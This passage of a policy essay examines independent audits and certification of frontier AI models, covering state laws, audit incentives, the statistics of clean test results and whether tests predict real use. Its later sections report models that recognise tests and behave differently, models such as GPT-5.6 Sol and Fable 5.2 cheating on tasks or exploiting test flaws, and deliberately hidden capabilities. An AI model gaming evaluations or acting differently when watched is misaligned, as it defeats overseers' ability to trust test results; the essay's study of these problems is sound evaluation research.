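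Law firms disagree about what the Illinois auditor judges. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini say the audit covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. DLA Piper's reading seems more likely to be right, because the firm quotes the audit clause and ties it to that section.

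On either reading, the auditor judges the company rather than the model, and the company writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous and the measures it will take. A developer that promises little can therefore comply easily. If Larch's developer promised only a yearly pathogen test in English, and ran it, an honest auditor would report substantial compliance.

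Illinois has better publication rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer the law covers, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so companies may well worry more about the published report than the fine.

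The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is less demanding. Its six corporate signatories agreed to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The company chooses the evaluator and will probably pay for the work. As the National Law Review points out, the Accord has no auditor qualifications, definition of independence, test methods or duty to publish, and no government role in approving evaluators. It is not legally binding, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’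 AI development*.

Auditing firms have noticed the missing rules and have an interest in seeing them written. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator could accept a narrow scope, or review controls it had helped to design, and still satisfy the Accord. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and the minimum qualifications she recommends would probably exclude some of its cheaper competitors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also by an auditor, argues openly on commercial grounds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. The auditors' self-interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell audits, but it doesn't make either argument wrong. An auditor who loses work to cheaper and less careful rivals is in a good position to know that it happens.

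### What happens when the assessed company pays

In all these schemes, the assessed company chooses and pays the evaluator, or may do so. Evaluators who want to be hired again may therefore report what the client wants to hear. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

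Gujarat already required plants with high pollution potential to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant picked its auditor and paid it. The researchers took 473 of these plants and left 240, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other 233 they changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
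- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). When independent engineers measured plants in the same group, 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were making up passing numbers. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad firms with good ones.

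The plants' pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (a fifth of the typical spread between readings). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which apparently had little reason to clean up while they could buy a passing report.

The incentive carries over to AI because it comes from clients choosing their own auditors. SB 813's payment rule would have done little in Gujarat. Auditors there already expected to lose a client after a failing result, so clients did not need to offer them extra money for a passing one.

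The effect is probably not the same size for evaluators of frontier models. Gujarat's auditors competed for routine work at low prices, and few people outside the regulator read their reports, whereas an evaluator of frontier models has a public reputation to lose. Some evaluators may also be biased towards reporting too much risk. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted the leading safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, whose supporters, she writes, generally favour slowing AI development. Gujarat's remedy would also help with that bias, because a repeat measurement exposes false alarms as well as false passes.

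Some of these remedies transfer to AI better than others. Random assignment worked with hundreds of plants and a pool of interchangeable auditors, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and few firms able to assess them. A lottery among two or three evaluators would still leave each evaluator dependent on the same clients.

A central pool looks more practical. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Anthropic also has an interest here, since evaluators would assess it. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of running the Act. A legislature could fund audits the same way and have the agency choose the auditors.

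AI evaluations differ from pollution tests most in how easily they can be repeated. Rerunning a set of requests on the same version of a model is easier than climbing a smokestack to take new measurements, provided that the evaluator kept its records and the developer kept the version. Suppose an evaluator sent 500 requests to Larch and wrongly graded 50 of the replies. If a public checker regraded 20 replies at random, it would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the errors. But if the evaluator had overlooked a single reply with usable help for making a pathogen, the same check would have only a 4% chance of finding it. Spot checks can therefore catch a careless or dishonest evaluator, but they would probably miss one rare, dangerous mistake unless the checker regraded nearly everything.

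An AI safety audit may also produce no measurement that someone else can repeat. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same soot against the same legal limit. The Illinois auditor decides whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a framework, and two honest auditors could disagree about that. A checker could still confirm whether the auditor read the documents and interviewed the staff it claims to have interviewed, but this tests effort more than accuracy. A legislature that wants the protection that worked in Gujarat should ask evaluators for at least some results that someone else can reproduce.

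Even a truthful report may change little if the company can ignore it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* studied 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. It found no specific and proportionate fix that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding in 154 of these cases (86%). Some companies may have fixed problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluator, so 86% is an upper bound on how often they did nothing. In Gujarat, the reports went to a regulator with power over the plants, which is probably part of why the plants cleaned up. The Illinois reports will also go to an official who can sue, whereas those under the White House Accord will go to the company's own board.

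### How much power a private evaluator may have

American constitutional law limits how far a government can hand its decisions to private bodies. The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court objected in particular that the law gave some companies power over competitors whose interests were often opposed to theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a revised system because a public commission made the final decision on coal prices and could approve, reject or change what boards of producers proposed.

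*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied this reasoning to a modern programme. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set the rate the companies pay. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the commission rubber-stamped the estimates, which take effect if the commission doesn't act within 14 days.

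The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion stressed that the private company is subordinate to the commission. The company must follow the commission's rules and may not make policy, and anyone it harms can ask the commission to review the matter afresh. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority and wrote separately that she doubted the Constitution contains an independent rule against private delegation.

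The schemes in California and Illinois look safe under this reasoning. An IVO's assessment binds nobody, because no developer needs one. An Illinois auditor writes a report, but the attorney general decides whether to sue and a court decides whether to impose a penalty. The competing engineers in California's working groups only advise the agency, so they lack the power over rivals that was at issue in *Carter Coal*. Because these are state laws, the part of the federal doctrine that concerns Congress's legislative power doesn't apply, but the due-process objection to giving a company power over its rivals does. States also have their own delegation rules. California's courts generally allow delegation if the legislature settles the basic policy and provides safeguards against abuse, as the state's supreme court held in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968).

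The House discussion draft of June 2026 would give private evaluators a larger role but leave enforcement to the government. Frontier developers would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. The federal testing centre would set the IVOs' qualifications, receive their results, and refer problems to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This division of roles is close to the one the Supreme Court approved in *Consumers' Research*.

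A law that banned the release of any model without a private evaluator's certificate would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, especially if developers could not appeal a refusal. Congress could reduce the risk by giving a public agency the power to approve the standard, hear appeals and overturn the evaluator's decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration keeps similar authority when it lets manufacturers' employees make some of its safety findings.

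Letting private evaluators punish violations would carry more risk than letting them report them. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority too much power to enforce federal rules. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in June 2025 and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*.

These safeguards require money and expertise. An agency that can overrule an IVO on whether a model would help someone make a pathogen needs staff who understand both the model and the biology, and the shortage of such people is a major reason for using private evaluators. The Constitution may not require much review in practice, since the estimates in *Consumers' Research* could take effect without any action by the commission. But a review that does only enough to satisfy a court could easily miss a bad evaluation.

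## How much a clean test result proves

Even an honest and competent evaluator can produce a result that proves very little. Larch's testers found no usable help in 500 replies. This is weak evidence that the model meets standard S, which requires that it give such help in response to fewer than one request in a thousand, because a model slightly over that limit would pass the same test more often than not.

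Before running a test, testers can calculate how much a clean result would prove. But the calculation needs some numbers that no test can supply, so someone has to choose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose each request has the same probability p of getting a harmful reply, independently of the others. The probability that n requests produce no harmful reply is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. That value is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

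Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If none gets a harmful reply, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For Larch's 500 requests, the bound is 0.60%, six times what S allows. The testers would need 2,995 requests without a harmful reply to lower the bound to one in a thousand.

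The 95% confidence level means that a model with a harm rate of 0.57% would pass the test only 5% of the time. The probability that the tested model's rate is below 0.57% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely it seemed, before the test, that the model was dangerous.

Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this use as a regulatory requirement. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule uses only the sample size, so Larch's bound would be 0.60% even if the graders were incompetent.

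### False certification

If a certifier passes every model that gives no harmful replies in a test of n prompts, a model that gives harmful replies to a fraction p of prompts will pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For a test of 520 prompts, Kaur puts this probability of false certification at 0.5% if the model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts, 59.4% at a rate of 0.1%, and 94.9% at 0.01%. The test therefore detects common harms well but is nearly useless for rare ones.

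If Larch's true rate were 0.2%, twice the limit, there would still be a 37% chance that all 500 replies were harmless. A developer allowed three tries, each with new requests, would have about a 75% chance of at least one clean result. So the certifier needs to know about every attempt, including the failed ones.

These figures do not measure the share of certified models that are unsafe. If nearly every model developers submit is acceptable, nearly every certified model will be acceptable too, however weak the test. To work out what a clean result implies about one model, the certifier has to compare the possibility that the model is acceptable with the possibility that it is unsafe.

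### The likelihood ratio

Kaur compares an unsafe model, which gives harmful replies to 0.1% of prompts, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. Over 520 prompts, the unsafe model has a 59.4% chance of a clean result and the acceptable model has a 77.1% chance. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, about 0.77. In general, for harm rates p_u (unsafe) and p_s (acceptable), the ratio for a clean result is:

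[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence, and smaller ratios are stronger evidence that the model is acceptable. An official who put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50% before the test should now put it at about 44%.

520 prompts are too few whether the unsafe model is compared with one that is twice as safe or with one that never gives a harmful reply. In the second case, the ratio falls only to 0.59.

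A clean result proves much more when the harm is common. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 prompts give a ratio of 0.07, and the official's 50% drops to about 7%. Kaur uses this against critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless, and it does seem to answer them for harms this frequent.

A single harmful reply can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result. At the lower pair of rates, one harmful reply in 520 gives a ratio of 1.54. This is modest evidence that the model is unsafe, but it is stronger than the evidence a clean result gives that the model is acceptable. At the higher pair, an unsafe model would give about five harmful replies on average, so seeing only one is evidence that the model is acceptable. One harmful reply and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 0.13%.

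All of this concerns how often a model gives harmful replies. A single reproducible reply is almost enough to show that a model can give usable help with a pathogen, while a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't. A certificate should therefore state that it concerns the rate of harmful replies.

### How much evidence a certifier needs

A certifier can derive the required likelihood ratio from the losses caused by the two possible errors. Let L be the loss from certifying an unsafe model divided by the loss from refusing an acceptable one. Let O₀ be the prior odds, which are the probability before the test that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable.

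Certifying is the better choice if its expected cost is no greater than that of refusing:

P(unsafe) × cost of false certification ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of wrongful refusal

Rearranging, the odds that the model is unsafe must be at most 1/L. The odds after the test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio must be no higher than a threshold τ (tau):

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Suppose certifying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as refusing an acceptable one, and the prior odds are even. Then τ is 0.01, and the certifier's standard of proof should be at most about a 1% chance that the model is unsafe. The table shows how many prompts are needed to meet that standard, assuming an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

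| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean replies | Clean replies needed for τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, enough for the first row only. Larch's 500 requests belong in the second row, with a ratio of 0.78. A certifier with L at 100 could approve Larch on that evidence only if it had put the chance that Larch was unsafe at about 1.3% or less before the test, so the test would have contributed almost nothing to the decision.

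If the harm is ten times rarer, the certifier needs ten times as many prompts. Making L ten times larger increases the number of prompts by only half (from 9,204 to 13,806 in the second row), because that number grows with the logarithm of L. Officials can therefore disagree a good deal about costs without changing the size of the test much, but they need to be precise about the harm rate.

Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. Machines can send far more, but it is probably harder to write 92,097 requests that really differ and to have people who know the biology check the doubtful replies.

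The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author, Kaur, who says that the mathematics is elementary and the harm rates are assumed. The simple mathematics is hardly a weakness, since anyone with a calculator can check the figures in the table. The assumed rates are a more serious problem, because nobody has good estimates of how often frontier models give usable help with pathogens, so a certifier can't be sure which row of the table applies.

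### The cost of demanding a clean result

Another difficulty with these sample sizes is that acceptable models will rarely produce a clean result. A model with a true rate of 0.05% is acceptable in the second row of the table, but it has a 99% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in 9,204. A certifier who insisted on a clean result would refuse almost every such model.

The certifier could send more prompts and allow some failures. By the same likelihood-ratio calculation, 15 or fewer harmful replies in 30,000 would also meet the threshold of 0.01. An acceptable model would pass this test about 57% of the time, so the certifier would still often wrongly refuse acceptable models. Officials might also find it hard to defend certifying a model that had given usable help with a pathogen 15 times during the test.

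If the developer fixed those 15 replies and submitted the new version, testers would have to try it on new prompts, because a model that now refuses 15 known requests may still answer others like them.

Demanding a clean result works better if acceptable models almost never give harmful replies, which may be true of some models with good filters. If the acceptable rate is effectively zero, an acceptable model always passes, and the test in the second row needs only 4,603 prompts. The choice of test therefore depends on how safe a good model can be, which certifiers would have to learn from experience.

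### Why related prompts count for less

The requests in real test sets are rarely independent, because people tend to write a limited number of basic requests and then reword them. Suppose Larch's testers wrote 20 questions about pathogens and produced 25 versions of each. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the other 24, so those extra refusals add little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If m is 25 and ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Larch's 500 requests then have an effective sample size of about 147, and the upper bound on its harm rate rises from 0.60% to roughly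 2%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the similarity directly.

The similarity can be much greater. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, measured ρ at about 0.9 in groups of about 45 questions, so each group provided little more evidence than a single question. At that level, Larch's 500 requests would count as about 22 independent ones. In safety research, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates that treating rewordings and repeated replies as independent would have inflated one of its samples more than a hundredfold. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of image generators across cultures, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts based on 1,452 underlying harms. Its main finding held up when the researchers averaged the results within groups, so the correction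 doesn't always change the conclusion.

Sometimes readers can't make the correction because the developer hasn't published enough. In 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led its Claude 2 model to give a reply worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but Anthropic didn't publish how many of those were harmful. Kaur calculates that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would produce at least one bad reply. Readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which matters more to users.

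NIST's *New Report* makes a related distinction between a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark and its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of performance on that population have larger error bars because the benchmark is only a sample of it. A certifier who says that Larch meets S is making a claim about performance on the wider population.

### Positive controls

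A test may come back clean because the model is acceptable or because the test can't detect the harm. To tell these apart, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous capability. They run the same test on it as on Larch and record how often it gives the harmful reply. If they can't get that reply from the control either, the clean result is not evidence that Larch is acceptable.

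An obvious control for a test of safety filters is the same model with its filters removed, and developers already give CAISI such versions. If the unfiltered Larch gave usable help and the filtered one didn't, the difference would be due to the filters. If neither did, the evaluators would need to try another capable model on the same questions to find out whether Larch lacked the knowledge or the questions were poor.

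Positive controls are especially valuable when experts adapt their questions to the model's replies. Kaur gives an invented example in which an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.11 (the 10% failure rate against unsafe models divided by the 90% failure rate against acceptable ones), and three independent failures have a combined ratio below 0.01. That is as much evidence as 9,204 clean replies provide in the table. But if the same experts succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign has a ratio of only 0.67, so a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence.

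Campaigns require more resources than this suggests. Each counts as a single trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, and repeating it means starting again with a different expert or a fresh setup. The success rates also need evidence. Ten successes in ten campaigns against the control would show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 74%. The rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because the evaluator first needs models that are known to be acceptable.

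Researchers can build controls by hiding a known capability in a model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models that show a capability only when the prompt contains a password, then checked whether various methods could bring it out without the password. The paper cautions that a capability hidden this way may be easier to find than one hidden naturally, and that the experiments don't cover developers who deliberately conceal capabilities from auditors. A control also overstates the power of a test if the target model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

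Evaluators also need to check why a model refused. *SoK* (2026), a study of security certification under the international Common Criteria scheme, points out that a device hasn't passed if it rejects a forged credential because of an unrelated error. Likewise, Larch hasn't passed if some of its 500 harmless replies were server errors or misunderstandings of the question.

A test with working controls can still miss a real effect if its sample is too small. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio, found no effect in individual participants, although its controls worked. The researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

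### When an attacker can keep trying

An AI agent may get many chances at a long task, so a low success rate per attempt is not enough to make eventual success unlikely. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a clean result implies about a whole series of attempts. It considers a common kind of test in which evaluators divide a dangerous task into stages, start the agent at the beginning of each stage, and let it try a few times.

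One example is a four-stage task from an earlier evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every stage. Suppose a certifier wants 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the forty failed runs support this claim for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only 10 attempts.

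The difference arises because an agent that loses its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps it needs four successes in total. The test record is the same in both cases, so a certifier has to find out how much progress an attacker would lose in practice after a failure. A hacker who has already broken into one machine on a network usually doesn't have to start again after failing to break into the next.

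Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that an agent is never more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than in the test. The test can't confirm this, and the assumption would be false if the agent learned from its mistakes.

### A certificate with a public pass mark

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certification procedure. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ (delta), and the range of inputs that the certificate covers. Technicians then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate within that range, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ. Anyone can later repeat the test using the same δ and input range.

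The technical stage uses a method called RoMA, which measures near misses as well as failures. Testers make many small random changes to an input and, after each one, record the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically adjusted to follow one, the testers can use the curve to calculate how often the system would fail. A second method, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error.

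RoMA uses near misses to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, which Kaur's method can't do. But the estimate is only as good as the curve's fit in its extreme tail, where there may be no data to check it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve often doesn't fit when testers introduce typing errors into a language model's input, and that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. They report that the estimates in one such experiment were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That error is small for a system that fails about 5% of the time, but it is larger than the entire 0.1% that S allows.

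RoMA also treats failures as random accidents and does not cover deliberate attacks. This suits the paper's main example, an automatic braking system that might miss a pedestrian because of glare. It fits pathogen requests poorly, because there the certifier is mostly worried about people trying to make the model fail.

For the braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They write that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't do the calculation. The formula they cite, Hoeffding's inequality, would in its standard form require about 2.3 billion billion images for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. Even the rule of three requires about three billion runs without a failure, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates. The procedure therefore looks workable for moderate failure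 rates but not for the rate in the braking example.

### Who should choose the numbers

The first stage of Levy and Perl's procedure is more useful to a certifier of frontier models than the second. They argue that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can settle the acceptable failure rate, because it is a decision about how much harm society will tolerate. This seems right, and it also applies to Kaur's cost ratio, since expertise in testing doesn't qualify anyone to weigh the two errors against each other. A legislature could set the ratio itself or tell an agency to set it after public comment.

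L should also be higher under a voluntary scheme than under licensing, because a refusal does less harm when certification is voluntary. Under California's SB 813, two independent verification organizations could use very different cost ratios without stating them.

Levy and Perl's procedure has the authority choose the failure rate and the range of inputs, but doesn't give it the choice of confidence level. This is a gap, because a technician who chose 90% instead of 99% would make the certificate much easier to get.

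Prior odds are harder to assign because they are a judgment of fact, and the people who know most about a new model work for its developer and have the most to gain from a low figure. With L at 100, an official who accepts prior odds of 1 to 100 gets a threshold of 1 and can certify the model without any test. Odds of 1 to 1 are a reasonable default for a first certificate because they make the developer supply nearly all of the evidence, but they assume that half the models submitted are unsafe. If the true share is much lower, the certifier will ask for more testing than is justified.

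An agency could replace the default prior odds with a figure based on how earlier models turned out. That record might build up within a few years for common harms, but there will hopefully never be enough epidemics to provide one, so officials will still have to set those odds by judgment and defend them in public. In either case, they shouldn't count the same evidence twice. If the developer's own tests have already lowered the prior odds, an evaluator who repeats the same prompts adds very little evidence.

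It would help if the evaluator published the counts, the grouping of the prompts, the positive control results and the likelihood ratio, and the certifier then applied a public threshold. Readers who disagreed with the prior odds could substitute their own. Kaur's proposed reporting template includes all of these items, along with the L and O₀ behind the threshold. A draft NIST guide to benchmark testing also asks evaluators to quantify their uncertainty and avoid overgeneralising, according to Executive Gov. But in a preliminary review of nine public reports from developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials, and none with the information about related prompts needed to interpret it.

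## Why a test result may not describe the model in use

With enough varied requests, Larch's testers could measure its harm rate as precisely as they liked, but only for the system they tested and under the conditions of the test. Customers may use a different system in different conditions, and Larch may behave differently when it doesn't appear to be in a test. Whether test results hold in use matters for release decisions, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie to risk thresholds that evaluations inform, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

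### Identifying the system

A certificate should specify more than a name like "Larch 1.2", because the same weights can run with or without filters or web access, and under different instructions from the company that deploys them. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, received both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with safeguards removed. A result from one version may be badly wrong for the other.

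Family names are worse, because a certificate for "Gemini 4" would cover both Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and its Gemini 4 Neon. The testing firm Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 18.6% for Hydrogen and 8.0% for Neon, in reports dated six days apart in November 2026.

A certificate should therefore identify the exact weights, the safeguards, the tools the model can use, and settings such as its standing instructions and how long it may work unsupervised. The certifier also has to decide in advance which changes void it. A reasonable set of rules might be:

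| Change after the test | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights, including further training | Void until retested |
| A safeguard removed or loosened | Void until retested |
| A safeguard added or tightened, such as the classifier added to Fable 5 | Stands, if a short retest finds no new problem |
| New tools, or longer unsupervised work | Void for claims about what the model does as an agent |

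The rule about weights is strict because nobody can reliably predict from the size of a change how much the model's behaviour will change. Further training can alter that behaviour qualitatively. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, and that many companies build products on models that an outside supplier updates without notice. A hospital with a certified chatbot built on Larch could lose the certified configuration overnight and not know it. The certifier could require the supplier to announce updates or to keep the tested version available.

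Even an unchanged system can meet conditions that the test left out. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the model had misbehaved in ways the company's existing evaluations "had not captured". OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. That is some evidence that tests can predict behaviour if they resemble the real work, including its length. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a November paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a chatbot's model behaves as a conversation develops. Larch's 500 requests were all single prompts, so a certificate based on them shouldn't cover long conversations.

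### Capabilities that the testers fail to bring out

Elicitation is how testers try to get a model to show the most it can do. If they do it badly, a capable model gets a clean result. Positive controls help, but a method that brings out a capability in the control may not bring it out in the model under test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that a test can understate a model's ability if its questions don't suit that model. They showed models transcripts of conversations, asked a few fixed questions about whether each came from a test or from real use, and scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions to suit GPT-4.1, and using a fixed set like that understated some models' ability by up to 0.08.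 That is a large error compared with the gap of 0.13 between the best and worst of the 12 models.

The same could happen with pathogen questions. A certifier should therefore report how hard the testers tried: how many expert hours they spent, which tools they gave the model, and whether they adapted their methods to it. The record can support the claim that these testers, with these resources, did not obtain usable help, but not the much broader claim that Larch cannot give it.

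### Models that recognise a test

Li and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. The 12 models they studied scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 transcripts, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than its predecessors. The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on what models do unprompted, since a model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. Developers don't have to train for evaluation awareness deliberately. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied reasoning about tests and grading that emerged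 while OpenAI was training a model to be more capable.

Suppose Larch recognises 80% of the test requests as tests and always refuses those, but treats the rest as it would treat real ones. Its harm rate in the test is then a fifth of its harm rate in use, so zero harmful replies in 500 would put the upper bound on its harm rate in use at about 3%, not 0.6%. If an unsafe model recognised every request, it would be as certain to pass as a perfectly safe one, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and more requests wouldn't help.

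Measurements of whether models behave differently when told they are being tested are mixed so far. One of the clearer examples is in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by peralice (2026). In a task that offered a chance to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

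OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Its researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar real tasks from its coding tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. References to being tested appeared in 57% to 84% of the models' test runs and 5% to 24% of their real ones. Performance seemed to depend on how the models interpreted the test's purpose. Models that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time. Those that interpreted it as a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real tasks only approximately.

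A certifier therefore can't lower every result by a standard amount or base the correction on a model's awareness score. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran several kinds of awareness test on 37 open-weight models and found that the results were mostly unrelated, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant. They also varied how they introduced harmful requests. On average, models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12% when told that the situation was real. So the models were about as careful when told the situation was real as when told they were being graded. Most of the models were small, so the finding may not hold for frontier models.

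The most direct way to check whether a model behaves differently in tests is to compare its test results with logs of real use, as OpenAI did, but this is only possible once people are using the model. Before release, testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, which is one reason IAPS wants developers to keep that reasoning readable. But models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so finding no such signs is weak evidence that the model didn't notice.

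### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a test result can depend more on the testers' scoring rule than on anything else in the test. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is not the time the model spends working.

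Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some cases it exploited flaws in the test to get at hidden information about the expected answers. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
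| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

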